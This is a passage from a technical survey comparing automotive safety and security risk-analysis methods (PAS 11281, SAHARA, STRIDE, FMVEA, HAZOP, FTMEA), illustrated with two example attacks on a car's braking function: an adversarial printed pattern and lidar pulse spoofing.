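| Exposure | E2 | E4: the attacker chooses or creates the situation | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3: the attacker also distracts the driver | C3 | C3 |
| Sum | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ASIL | None | D | D | D |

The rating for the missed pedestrian rises from no ASIL to the highest one. Most analysts would not raise the rating that far, because distracting the driver through the infotainment system requires a break-in as well as attack A. If only exposure changes, the sum is 8 and the rating is ASIL B, the same as for the broader description "driving on an urban road". An analyst who had already chosen that description would therefore see no change from exposure.

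The rating for ghost braking cannot rise because all three of its grades are already at their maximum. The severity scale also ends at fatal injuries, so a laser that stops one car and an attack that stops every car of that model at once both get S3.

The entry on component failures is doubtful. The table defines exposure as being in a situation where a failure would be dangerous, not as how often the component fails. An attack that makes the lidar fail more often does not change the traffic around the car.

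BSI concludes only that an ASIL based on random failures might be insufficient once attacks are considered. A higher ASIL may not solve this, because it brings stricter design and testing against faults, and a lidar that fully meets ASIL D could still report a false obstacle if an attacker sends it the right pulses.

### Sensor spoofing in the 2018 text

Britain's Department for Transport published cybersecurity principles for connected and automated vehicles in 2017, which were among the documents the authors consulted. Principle 8.1, which is directly relevant to attack B, requires a system to withstand corrupt, invalid or malicious data or commands through its external and internal interfaces while remaining available for its primary use. It explicitly includes "sensor jamming or spoofing."

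The code's last annex matches each principle to a clause. Principle 8.1 is matched to clause 7.11.6, under which the system should withstand corrupt, invalid or malicious *communications* on *external* interfaces while maintaining safe operation. A note lists flooding, denial of service and jamming, but the clause and note omit the principle's references to spoofing and sensors. The clause also replaces the principle's aim of remaining available for primary use with maintaining safe operation, which a car could achieve by stopping safely whenever somebody points a laser at it, even though it would then be unavailable for its primary use.

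Principle 4.4 is covered little better. It requires secondary measures wherever an automated function depends critically on the accuracy or availability of sensor data or external data. The annex matches it to the clauses on suppliers and on external services and devices, neither of which is about the car's own sensors. Clause 7.10.2 uses the word "spoofed", but for data in transit between components, whereas in attack B the data is false before it leaves the lidar.

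This may be an oversight. The annex also refers to a clause 9.4, although the code has only eight clauses, so nobody seems to have checked the matches closely. Clause 5.5 does cite cameras that recognise road signs as an innovation that can undermine the assumptions of an earlier risk assessment. A company that used clause 7.11.6 as a checklist could pass without considering attacks A or B, although it would identify both if it took seriously the general clauses on single components, unusual behaviour and evolving threats.

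### Relation to ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155

PAS 11281 came out almost three years before ISO/SAE 21434. Stroud compared the two in *PAS 11281*, a talk about the planned revision, at a June 2025 meeting of the international working group on dependable computing (IFIP WG 10.4, 2025). His slides are dated June 2026, but that must be a mistake, because they invite comments on a draft of the new edition, which was published in April 2026.

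In Stroud's comparison, ISO/SAE 21434 covers financial, operational and privacy damage as well as safety, but only for road vehicles, while PAS 11281 covers safety alone across the whole road system. The international standard provides a general framework for managing risk, including methods of risk assessment, and leaves the choice of controls open. The British code recommends particular design features but has no rating method of its own. The two are therefore complementary: a company could use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to rank possible attacks and then turn to clause 7 for defences. Stroud calls the code's advice concrete but also describes the code as focusing on requirements rather than mechanisms. The second description seems closer to the text, since clause 7.11.6 specifies what the car should withstand but not how.

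UN Regulation 155 legally obliges manufacturers to manage a broad range of cybersecurity threats. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. In November 2020, the UN's forum for vehicle rules endorsed a document on how to interpret the regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2020). Stroud quotes three passages of that document that name PAS 11281:2018. They suggest using it to consider safety and security together when assessing risks and when testing a vehicle type, and using it with other standards on claims, arguments and evidence to justify design decisions.

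The last suggestion gives security-informed safety cases a small role in type approval. All three passages use the word "may", so a manufacturer can satisfy the regulation without consulting the code.

### The 2026 edition

BSI published the revised code, *PAS 11281:2026 Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), on 7 April 2026. The National Protective Security Authority sponsored it, as GEA's *PAS 11281*, a notice to the garage-equipment trade, had announced before the public consultation. BSI says the revision is meant to update the code and align it with a wider set of British standards for self-driving vehicles. It says the code covers "cyber, cyber-physical and physical security risks" that could compromise safety.

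The scope clause now broadly divides the work between security management, which identifies the threat, the vulnerability and a possible mitigation, and safety management, which assesses the consequences and manages the risk. For attack A, the security team would report that a pattern can hide a pedestrian from the detector, and the safety team would establish whether the car then fails to brake. According to a note, safety staff can also find new vulnerabilities, and security staff can find new hazards. That goes a little further than the 2018 annex, in which attacks typically change only the likelihood of known hazards.

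According to the same clause, the focus is on digital communication between the vehicle and the outside world, and BSI counts computer vision that reads road signs as a form of it. The consultation draft, BSI's *PAS 11281:2025 Connected automotive ecosystems* (2025), already had this wording. In 2018 the sign-reading camera was an example of a technology to monitor. It is now treated as a receiver, which makes a forged speed-limit sign a false message. An engineer can check the sign as clause 7.11 would have them check any other message, by asking whether the source is trustworthy and whether something else, such as a map, confirms it.

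Attacks A and B are further from this example than a forged sign is, because neither a pedestrian nor an empty road sends the car a message. The scope expressly excludes the security of the networks that carry communication to the vehicle, but it does not exclude sensors. BSI also names cyber-physical and physical risks, so a safety engineer has good grounds for treating both attacks as within the code's scope, but would still have to justify this to a colleague who reads "digital communication" narrowly.

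## SAHARA: rating security threats beside safety hazards

SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis) could supply the rating method that PAS 11281 lacks. Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) developed it at Graz University of Technology and the engineering company AVL by combining HARA with STRIDE, a threat checklist from the software industry. They did this because vehicles increasingly exchange data with their surroundings, so engineers can no longer assume that safety systems are immune to attack.

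An unrelated method is also called SAHARA. Kemmann and Trapp proposed it in *SAHARA* as a more systematic way to carry out hazard analysis itself, and Kemmann (2015) wrote a dissertation on it, also titled *SAHARA*.

### The STRIDE checklist

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE in 1999 to help developers recognise the kinds of attack that software tends to suffer, according to the textbook chapter *STRIDE*. The name is made up of the initials of six categories. Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns*, give examples from cars for the first five:

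- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else. For example, one control unit sends messages under another unit's identifier.
- Tampering is changing data in storage or in transit, such as intercepting an unprotected message and sending on an altered version.
- Repudiation is denying an action, or claiming one that never happened. Somebody might change a log file to show a message that the control unit never sent.
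- Information disclosure is giving information to someone who should not have it. A communication protocol might leak a cryptographic key.
- Denial of service is making a service unavailable, for instance by blocking the car's internal network so that no other unit can send anything.
- Elevation of privilege is doing something without having permission to do it.

An attack that researchers carried out on a production car illustrates the last category. As Dobaj and colleagues describe it, the attackers first studied the internal messages of another car of the same model (information disclosure). They then exploited weaknesses in a gateway computer's firewall to gain full control of the gateway (elevation of privilege). Finally, they sent forged messages reporting a speed below 5 km/h (spoofing), so the steering unit accepted parking commands while the car was travelling fast.

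To use STRIDE, analysts draw a diagram of the system's components, data stores and data flows, with "trust boundaries" separating parts that do not trust each other. They then identify which threat categories apply to each element. For example, only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow. Software can automate much of this, but the list of threats can grow very quickly as the system becomes more complex.

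### From a threat to a security level

Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, describe SAHARA as a sequence of five steps:

1. Analysts carry out HARA in the normal way. Each hazard receives an ASIL, a safety goal and a safe state.
2. They use STRIDE to list possible attacks on the system.
3. They grade each threat on three scales: the resources an attacker needs (R), the know-how an attacker needs (K) and the criticality of the threat (T).
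4. They combine the three grades into a security level (SecL).
5. They pass every threat with a T above 2 to the safety engineers, because it may violate a safety goal.

R and K stand in for probability. If an attack needs only everyday tools and no special knowledge, many people could carry it out, so the security level rises. The level also rises with T, which measures the damage. It is a counterpart to the ASIL, and Macher and colleagues intended it to help engineers decide how many countermeasures a threat needs. *strideSEA* (2025), which proposes another STRIDE-based method, criticises SAHARA for recommending no security controls and for assessing impact only qualitatively.

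The fifth step depends on T alone. This is sensible in one respect: a life-threatening attack reaches the safety engineers even if it seems very hard to carry out, provided somebody recognises that it is life-threatening. Suppose an attacker blinds the camera and the braking function switches itself off. A security analyst might regard this as the loss of a convenience feature and give it a T of 2, and the safety engineers would then never consider it.

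In *Steigerung der Betriebssicherheit von Personenkraftwagen durch Bedrohungsanalysen für die Informationssicherheit*, a German dissertation on threat analysis for cars, Dürrwang (2022) notes that analysts typically look first for violations of security properties such as integrity and only then ask whether safety is affected. Dürrwang assumes that security analysts have little contact with safety work and therefore often overlook safety goals. Dürrwang also finds that the methods proposed for vehicles, including SAHARA, do not use known hazards to search for threats, so analysts may never ask whether an attack could cause a hazard already on their list.

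This matters for attack A because the analysts know after the first step of SAHARA that the car might miss a pedestrian, but the second step does not require them to ask who could cause this. They find the attack only if the STRIDE diagram happens to lead them to it. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) instead derives the threats from the results of the safety analysis, an approach it credits to engineers at Bosch, and still classifies them with STRIDE. Attack A seems easier to find by starting from "the car misses a pedestrian" than from a data flow, although the analysts still need to know that such patterns exist.

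SAHARA also handles attacks with several stages poorly. Most known attacks on cars have more than one stage, but of the vehicle methods that Dürrwang reviewed, only EVITA, from a European research project, can identify such attacks. In the steering attack above, learning the message format harms nobody by itself, so an analyst who graded that step separately would probably give it a low T. This weakness matters less for attacks A and B, which need no break-in.

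### What a count of threats can show

The published application of SAHARA was to a battery management system, which monitors and controls the battery of an electric or hybrid car. Such a system is a favourable case for STRIDE because much of what can go wrong involves messages between electronic units. Chockalingam and colleagues found no other application of SAHARA in their survey, though they found four of FMVEA, a method that extends failure analysis to attacks.

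One way to measure the benefit of SAHARA is to count the hazardous situations before and after the security step. If the number rises, the analysts have recorded situations that HARA left out. But the count doesn't measure how many they still missed, and it depends on how finely they divide situations. A false temperature reading could be one entry, or two if they treat driving and charging separately.

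An extra entry can also be an old hazard with a new cause. Adding attacks A and B to the braking function's list would double it from two entries to four, but the car would still have only two ways of causing harm. Some of the increase might also come from looking a second time. A fairer test would compare SAHARA's results with those of a second HARA team that had the same number of hours but did not use STRIDE.

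### Rating attacks A and B

The table below rates both attacks, using words for the effort involved. The HARA grades are those for ordinary urban driving.

| Step | Attack A: printed pattern | Attack B: false lidar pulses |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE category | Unclear: spoofing, tampering or denial of service | Tampering, or perhaps spoofing |
| Resources (R) | Low to use a pattern, higher to design one | Fairly high: a suitable laser and electronics |
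| Know-how (K) | Low to use a pattern, high to design one | High |
| Criticality (T) | Above 2: a pedestrian may die | Above 2: a following car may crash into this one |
| Security level | High for somebody using a pattern, lower for its designer | Lower than for somebody using a pattern |
| Passed to the safety engineers? | Yes | Yes |
| Severity, exposure, controllability | S3, E4, C1 | S3, E4, C3 |
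| ASIL | B | D |

The two ratings rank the attacks in opposite orders. Attack B causes the hazard with the higher ASIL, but Attack A, with a ready-made pattern, has the higher security level because almost anyone could carry it out. Both orders are valid because the ratings measure different things. The ASIL sets how carefully engineers must guard against the hazard, whatever causes it, while the security level depends partly on how easy the particular attack is to carry out. An engineer who saw only one rating would get the priorities partly wrong.

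Attack A is hard to grade because designing the pattern takes far more skill than printing it. SAHARA has one grade for know-how, so the analysts must decide whether to grade the designer or the person who prints the pattern. Grading the person who prints it is more cautious, and probably right once a working pattern is public. Until then, grading the designer is more realistic.

The STRIDE category of attack B is harder to settle. Spoofing in STRIDE concerns a false identity, and an obstacle on the road has no identity for the lidar to check, so the category fits poorly despite the term "sensor spoofing". *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, by Fockel, Schubert and colleagues, has a closer parallel in its example of a highway driving system, where an attacker manipulates the satellite positioning data that the car receives. The paper classes this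 as tampering and attaches it to the connection that brings the data into the car. By analogy, attack B is tampering with the connection between the road and the lidar.

STRIDE can find threats to the light reaching a lidar only if the diagram includes that light as an input. An analyst who starts the diagram at the lidar's output cable will find threats to the cable but miss those to the light. STRIDE allows a wider diagram, and Dobaj and colleagues included the steering wheel and steering column in theirs. But the method was made for software, and analysts may not think to draw the road as a source of data.

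Even a wider diagram helps less with attack A. The camera records the pattern accurately, so nobody has tampered with the image in the ordinary sense. The attack could loosely be classed as spoofing, because the pedestrian passes for background, or as denial of service, because the detector no longer works for this pedestrian. The classification doesn't change R, K or T, but it may affect the defence. The usual defences are authentication against spoofing and integrity checks against tampering, and neither would make the pedestrian detectable.

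Once a threat reaches the safety engineers, they have to choose an exposure grade, which is meant for driving situations rather than attackers. *Standard Compliant Hazard and Threat Analysis for the Automotive Domain*, which describes a separate method for combining HARA with threat analysis, matches exposure grades to likelihoods of attack. An attack that an owner or beginner can trigger is "certain", which corresponds to E4. One that takes an organised group is "rare", which corresponds to E0, the grade for incredible events such as earthquakes. If engineers used this match to grade attack B, and thought that only an organised group could mount it, the exposure would be E0 and ghost braking would have no ASIL. SAHARA's separate security level avoids this problem, as long as nobody uses the attacker's effort a second time to lower the exposure.

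### SAHARA and the later standard

ISO/SAE 21434 appeared six years after SAHARA and does not mandate a rating scheme. Dobaj and colleagues therefore name SAHARA as one of the methods companies may use for the standard's threat analysis. They chose a different method, HEAVENS, for their case study of a steering control unit, although Macher was a co-author.

The standard's example scheme rates attack feasibility by the time needed, the attacker's expertise and knowledge of the product, the window of opportunity and the equipment. SAHARA's know-how grade (K) roughly covers expertise and knowledge, and its resources grade (R) covers equipment, but neither covers time or opportunity. Opportunity matters for attack B because the attacker has to aim at a moving car from a suitable position, yet the R and K grades would be the same whether the car was parked or travelling at 60 km/h. For attack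 A, analysts can use the standard's scheme to record the weeks spent designing a pattern, but they still have to decide whether to rate the pattern's designer or its user.

SAHARA also gives damage a single criticality grade, whereas the standard considers safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately. HEAVENS separates them too and gives each a value of 0, 1, 10 or 100, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains. The wide spacing prevents several minor harms from adding up to a severe one. For attacks A and B the difference is small because the danger to life outweighs the other damage in either case.

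### Evaluations and extensions

Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos, in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, applied SAHARA and three other methods to a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and share speed commands by radio. They thought well of SAHARA's rating mechanism but found no clear direction on how to search a system for risks. Chockalingam and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, classing SAHARA as a method that identifies risks but does not analyse them. That is hard to reconcile with their own definition of risk analysis, which includes estimating the level of risk, as SAHARA's security level surely does. The problems with attacks A and B support Cioroaica and colleagues, because the attacks are fairly easy to grade once somebody has thought of them.

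Researchers also disagree about whether two teams would reach the same result. Cioroaica and colleagues expected little variation, because SAHARA strictly prescribes every step. Dürrwang considers existing rating schemes, including SAHARA's, rather subjective and hard to compare, and prefers to score each known vulnerability once and store the score in a database. Neither tested SAHARA with independent teams. Judging by Attack A, results could vary a good deal, since one team might grade the designer and another the user.

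Macher and colleagues later brought in DREAD, which scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Cioroaica and colleagues describe this as recommending DREAD instead of STRIDE for distributed systems, while *strideSEA* describes it as adding DREAD to rank threats. The second description makes more sense, because DREAD scores threats but has no categories to help find them. DREAD would suit attack A better than the original scales do, because it scores how easily an attack can be reproduced and how many users it affects. A printed pattern is easy to reproduce and may work on every car with the same detector.

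Other researchers have used SAHARA in larger methods. SESAME's *Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), a report from a European robotics project, describes a model that combines SAHARA with FMVEA and the Diamond model, which security analysts use to study intrusions. Combining them showed that the risk analysis methods left out the victim and the defences, both of which affect how well a system resists an attack. The model's developers also suggested adding time, so that analysts could reassess the attacker's capabilities and the system's resistance as they change. Another framework in the report adds attack trees, which break an attack down into the steps that lead to it. *ACTISM* (2024) found that an earlier vehicle study using STRIDE and SAHARA lacked this kind of attack modelling.

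More recently, Marques and colleagues (2026) combined STRIDE with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and reported that this identified attack paths more comprehensively. The catalogue gives analysts more specific attacks to look for than STRIDE's six general categories, provided that it lists the attack in question. Piatek (2025) proposed a single Weighted Safety Score for both hazards and threats, with weights that depend on the part of the vehicle. One score is easier to act on than an ASIL and a security level, but the order of attacks A and B would depend on the weights.

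## FMVEA and security-informed HAZOP: tracing attacks through components

SAHARA helps analysts rate threats but gives them little direction on where to look. Two older safety methods give more direction because analysts work through the system part by part. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each component could fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they consider how each signal or flow could depart from what the designers intended. Researchers have extended both methods to cover attacks.

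### From failure modes to threat modes

The US Department of Defense developed FMEA in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable. Engineers divide a system into components or functions and list the ways each one could fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, they record the causes and the effect on the system. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) lists three ratings among the usual columns of an FMEA table: severity, occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection (how likely it is to go unnoticed). Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10. Engineers multiply the three to get the risk priority number, which they use to decide which failures to deal with first.

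*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) applies such an analysis to a vehicle's camera. It lists 26 kinds of failure, from a dirty lens to dead pixels, each of which leaves the car with either no image or an altered one. Ceccarelli and Secci gave no risk ratings because they had no data to support credible ones. Effects can also be hard to judge. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Bombarda, Conti and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of 13 faults in an e-bike, and the results for five did not match what the engineers expected.

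Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues (2014), in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, extended the method to attacks and called the result failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). They kept the chain that leads from a cause to an effect and built a matching one for security:

| Failure | Attack |
|---|---|
| Failure cause: why the part fails | Vulnerability: a weakness that somebody can exploit |
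| Random event that sets off the failure | Threat agent: the person who exploits the weakness |
| Failure mode: how the part fails | Threat mode: how security fails |
| Failure effect: what this does to the system | Threat effect: what this does to the system |
| Failure probability | Attack probability |

The threat modes are the six STRIDE categories. A threat effect can be a loss of security, safety, reliability or availability. Engineers can therefore enter a broken cable and a forged message in the same table and grade their severity on the same scale.

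Likelihood is harder to put on one scale. FMVEA has four factors, each scored from 1 to 3:

- Motivation: 1 if the system is a target of opportunity, 3 if it is the attacker's main target.
- Capabilities: 1 if the attacker has little money and knowledge, 3 if the attacker has a lot.
- Reachability: 1 if the system has no network connection, 2 for a private network, 3 for a public one.
- Unusualness: 1 if the technology is restricted, 2 if it is commercially available, 3 if it is standard. Despite the name, the score is highest for the most common technology.

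Analysts add motivation and capabilities to get the "threat properties", and reachability and unusualness to get the "system susceptibility". The attack probability is the sum of all four, so it ranges from 4 to 12. According to Chockalingam and colleagues, analysts then multiply this by the severity to get a risk number.

An attack probability of 8 is a score, so it can't be compared with a component failure rate of once in ten million hours. Schmittner and colleagues say they had no data to calibrate the score against failure rates. The best they could find was an experiment with decoy industrial systems, which drew 39 attacks in 28 days, and they advised against using such figures in calculations.

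### The engine test stand

The worked example is a stand for testing engines in a factory. Measuring devices send their readings to a local operator's panel over an internal connection and report their own condition to a remote maintenance system over a mobile phone network. The published rows all concern one threat mode, spoofing, in which an attacker poses as a measuring device. The two attackers are an insider (motivation 3, capabilities 1) and a hacker (motivation 1, capabilities 2).

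| What the attacker does | Severity | Susceptibility | Attack probability: insider | Attack probability: hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends false measurements | Critical | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Sends false reports of the device's condition | Marginal | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts login credentials | Insignificant | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts changes to the configuration | Catastrophic | 4 | 8 | 7 |

The last row is rated catastrophic because the stand tilts the engine to test its lubrication in curves. If one device misses a change of settings and runs a different measuring cycle while the engine is tilted, the engine and the stand could be destroyed. The severity rating clearly separates this row from the others. The probability scores differ much less between rows, since they all lie between 7 and 9 and the insider always scores one point higher than the hacker.

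### Rows for attacks A and B

The same columns can hold both attacks on the braking function. The scores below are illustrative, and the four severity grades are assumed to count as 1 to 4 in the risk numbers.

| Column | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Object detector | Lidar |
| Vulnerability | Some printed patterns suppress the detection of a person | False pulses can pass for reflections of the lidar's own |
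| Threat agent | Somebody who prints a published pattern | A specialist with a laser and electronics |
| Threat mode | Denial of service, loosely | Tampering with the incoming light |
| Threat effect | The detector does not mark the pedestrian | The lidar reports an obstacle that is not there |
| System status | Pedestrian ahead, driver not reacting | Empty road ahead, another car close behind |
| System effect | The car does not brake, if camera and lidar must agree | The car brakes hard, if a report from the lidar is enough |
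| Severity | Catastrophic (4) | Catastrophic (4) |
| Reachability + unusualness | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Motivation + capabilities | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Attack probability | 8 | 10 |
| Risk number | 32 | 40 |

The reachability scores depart from the scale as written, which would give both attacks a 1 because neither uses a network. The table gives them a 3 because anybody at the roadside can reach the sensors with light.

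Attack B also comes out as more probable than attack A, although far fewer people could carry it out. In SAHARA, an attack that needs little know-how gets a higher security level, whereas in FMVEA a more capable attacker gets a higher score and no factor measures how much skill the attack demands. FMVEA's approach works for comparing two people who attempt the same attack, but not for comparing different attacks. Scoring every agent against every threat, as Schmittner and colleagues did, helps a little. The specialist would score 11 for attack A and 10 for attack B, a more sensible order. But the person with the printed pattern would still score 7 for attack B, despite being unable to carry it out.

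The vulnerability in attack A is hard to classify because the detector works as trained and its code may contain no mistake. An attacker can exploit the detector's sensitivity to a pattern, but this weakness fits poorly into Schmittner and colleagues' categories of hardware, software and network vulnerabilities. Software is the closest, but no programmer can fix the weakness by correcting a line of code. An analyst could instead name the braking logic as the vulnerability, because it lets one missed detection prevent braking. The choice affects whether the remedy is to retrain the detector or change the logic. It seems wise to record both vulnerabilities, since a retrained detector may still miss a person beside some other pattern.

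Attack B is difficult to assign to a failure mode, because a working lidar that measures the light reaching it has not failed in the ordinary sense. The analyst can solve this by describing the function instead of the device. If the lidar's function is to report real objects, then "reports an object that is not there" is a failure mode, whether the cause is a faulty circuit, a stray reflection or somebody with a laser. FMVEA allows this because it builds on the functional version of FMEA. The same approach covers attack A under the failure mode "does not mark a visible person". An analysis of the camera hardware alone would have no row for attack A, because the image is neither missing nor altered.

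### HAZOP and its guidewords

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain devised HAZOP for chemical plants in the 1960s. They assumed that hazards arise when a process departs from its design. A team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and combines a guideword with an attribute of the node to form a deviation. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) lists "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than" as common guidewords. For a pipe, combining "no" with "flow" gives the deviation "no flow", which means that nothing runs through it. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and for existing safeguards.

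The attribute can also be a signal, which suits the braking function. Applying "as well as" to the lidar's list of obstacles gives a list with an extra obstacle, which is the effect of attack B. Applying "part of" to the detector's list of pedestrians gives a list with a pedestrian missing, which is the effect of attack A. The team finds both deviations without deciding whether any component has failed. However, the guidewords do not supply the causes, so someone on the team has to know that a printed pattern can make a pedestrian disappear from the list.

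Bloomfield and colleagues make a HAZOP security-informed by adding security guidewords, bringing security specialists into the team and counting malicious acts among the possible causes. The team needs both safety and security expertise to judge how likely someone is to exploit a weakness, what would follow and whether the safeguards would work.

### The golf cart study

The TIGARS team carried out a security-informed HAZOP on its self-driving golf cart, separately from its trial of PAS 11281. They worked from a simplified diagram of the architecture and concentrated on three interfaces around the learned components, using a standard set of guidewords for data flows and data values. The hazard-log entry for a missing camera image came from this study and has these parts:

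| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Guideword | Data flow: no action |
| Deviation | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens |
| Hazard | Spurious safety stop |
| Mitigations | Cross-check against the lidar; checks before a test |
| Recommendations | Automatic checks for a failed camera feed and for poor image quality |

A stop counts as a hazard here because the cart makes an emergency stop whenever its adaptive cruise control fails, and frequent emergency stops are dangerous. The entry treats its two causes alike, but someone who tampers with the lens could also interfere with the lidar and defeat the cross-check.

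The team concluded that attacks on the learned components were a credible threat if somebody could alter their inputs or outputs. The conventional components were also vulnerable. False data sent to the planner, which sets the target speed, could make the cart hit an obstacle that the lidar had detected or stop in the middle of a junction.

In laboratory tests of the same cart, testers put a panel with a printed car in front of it, and the detector often labelled the panel a bed, apparently because of the blank space around the picture. The recommended checks would not catch this error, because the camera feed was live and the image was presumably clear. Nobody was trying to deceive the detector, but the error resembles attack A more than a dirty lens does.

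In other tests, a single wrong distance reading brought the cart to a complete stop. The team proposed that the cart react only to several brake signals in a row. This would filter out stray readings, but an attacker who could keep sending false pulses to the lidar for long enough would still stop the cart. The lidar cross-check also had problems because the lidar missed some obstacles in the camera's blind spot or misjudged their distance.

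### Combined and staged attacks

In both methods, analysts fill in a table one row at a time, and each row begins with a single failure or deviation. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that because FMEA covers only single causes, analysts may overlook attacks with several stages. In their own table, for example, they rate the theft of login credentials as insignificant because it does no immediate harm, though they note that an attacker could use the credentials for further attacks.

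In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) show how an attacker can combine two ordinary HAZOP deviations. They began with a conventional HAZOP of the gate that releases excess water from a dam. Applying guidewords to five parameters, such as the measured water level and the alarms, gave 18 deviations with accidental causes. They then re-examined two of these with an attacker in mind. In one, the level reading is too low, so the controller keeps the gate closed. In the other, the operator receives no alarm. Each has its safeguards, but an attacker who causes both during heavy inflow leaves the reservoir rising with nobody aware of it. A redundant level sensor may not help if both sensors send their readings over the same network.

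The braking function has the same problem. Suppose the car brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle. In the row for attack A, the analyst enters a minor effect because the lidar still detects the pedestrian. A row for a blinded lidar also gets a minor effect because the camera still detects the pedestrian. An attacker who does both at once can cause a death, but no row describes that combination. Adding rows for combinations soon becomes impractical because 18 deviations form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three.

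Some serious attacks do not involve a combination. Frempong-Kore and colleagues recount that in April 2025, hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through an internet-facing control page with a weak password. About 7.2 million litres of water escaped in four hours. A HAZOP team that considered malicious causes could have found this attack from a single row.

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives some evidence of how much FMVEA misses. It used a model of an autonomous boat to compare FMVEA with CHASSIS, which starts from the ways people use and misuse a system, and with STPA and its security extension, which start from unsafe control actions. FMVEA took 55 hours, CHASSIS 82.5 and STPA 105, but these figures overstate the time FMVEA saves because its analysis concentrated on one component,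 the boat's main computer. FMVEA found fewer hazards than the other two methods, and most of the hazards and threats it found involved a single component. Torkildson and colleagues judged none of the three sufficient for a system that learns.

Cioroaica and colleagues likewise warn that FMVEA can miss threats to a system as a whole, though they expect different teams to get similar results with it. The scores for attacks A and B suggest that such agreement depends on the teams choosing the same threat agents.

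A fault tree is better suited to combinations of causes. Engineers start from the hazard and work down to its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and with OR where one is enough. If either sensor can trigger braking, a pedestrian is missed only when both branches fail, so the tree uses AND to join the branch for the camera and detector to the branch for the lidar. In a dissertation on combined analysis, Steiner adds security causes to such trees so that analysts can find failure scenarios with several events. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) also includes defences in the tree. FMVEA rows can still supply events for the branches.

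### Measuring the link between faults and attacks

To calculate the probability of an AND, engineers multiply the probabilities of its branches, which is correct only if the branches are independent. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, drop that condition for a random hardware failure and a successful cyberattack on a vehicle. They join the two probabilities with a copula, a function C that turns separate probabilities into a joint one:

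P(both by time t) = C(F₁(t), F₂(t))

F₁ is the probability of a hardware failure by time t, and F₂ that of a successful attack. A parameter in C sets how strongly the two events depend on each other. If they are independent, C multiplies F₁ by F₂. In one set of results, the joint probability was 6.1% with independence, 10.4% with the strongest positive dependence tried and 2.6% with the strongest negative one. Li and colleagues also prove that an earlier security patch lowers the joint probability, but this follows fairly directly from their assumption that attacks become rarer and less successful after a patch.

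The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the figures. Li and colleagues chose the parameters themselves and tested the model only in simulation. The figures also do not fit the stated settings, which give the hardware only about a 0.09% chance of failing in the period. The probability of two events both happening cannot exceed that of the less likely one, so a joint probability of 6.1% is impossible unless, say, the simulated hardware was already old at the start. The model also covers the wrong pair of events for attacks A and B, because neither attack needs a hardware failure. The relevant dependence is between the two sensors, since one person may deceive both.

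Three engineers at Bosch took a different approach in March 2026. Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026), in *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, criticise FMVEA for leaving the links between failures and threats to expert judgement. In their method, engineers list the failure modes and threat modes that lead to the same effect, then estimate how far a measure against one also works against the other. This estimate is a correlation factor between −1 (it makes matters worse) and 1 (it helps fully). The factors for all relevant measures adjust the detection rating D:

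D′ = D − D × (sum of the factors)

Engineers round the result down, keep it between 1 and 10 and adjust the occurrence rating in the same way. They then calculate the risk priority number as usual. For example, a failure with severity 9, occurrence 1 and detection 6 has a risk priority number of 54. If a security measure has a factor of 0.5, the detection rating falls to 3 and the risk priority number to 27.

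In their case study, Armato and colleagues analysed a sensor-chip register that stores calibration values. A wrong value, whether from a fault or an attacker, could lead to false braking. A lock protects the register against unauthorised writing. They found that the lock also fully covers accidental writing and partly covers faults in the logic that handles writing. This lowered the risk numbers of these two failures, and the researchers concluded that a conventional FMEA had overestimated both numbers.

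They derived the factors from the chip's circuit diagram, for example by measuring how much of the logic that can affect a faulty output is also under an attacker's control. This is easier to check than an expert's guess, but the validation is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the abstract, they describe the factors as validated against data from injected faults and attacks. In the conclusion, they say that the factors come from structural analysis and leave the comparison with dynamic simulation to future work. The lower risk numbers don't independently support the factors, because the formula calculates those numbers from the factors.

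Adding the factors can also mislead. Two measures with a factor of 0.5 each lower the detection rating to 1, the best possible, even if both catch the same half of the errors. Once the lock counts as protection against accidents, an attacker who defeats it removes a safety measure too.

Engineers could use this method on the electronics inside the lidar, but attack B leaves those untouched. For attack A, they would need a similar structural analysis of the detector. That would probably reveal little, since a large part of the image can influence each detection, and the analysis would show only that a pattern could affect the result, not how often it would.

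## STPA-Sec: finding attacks that lead to unsafe control

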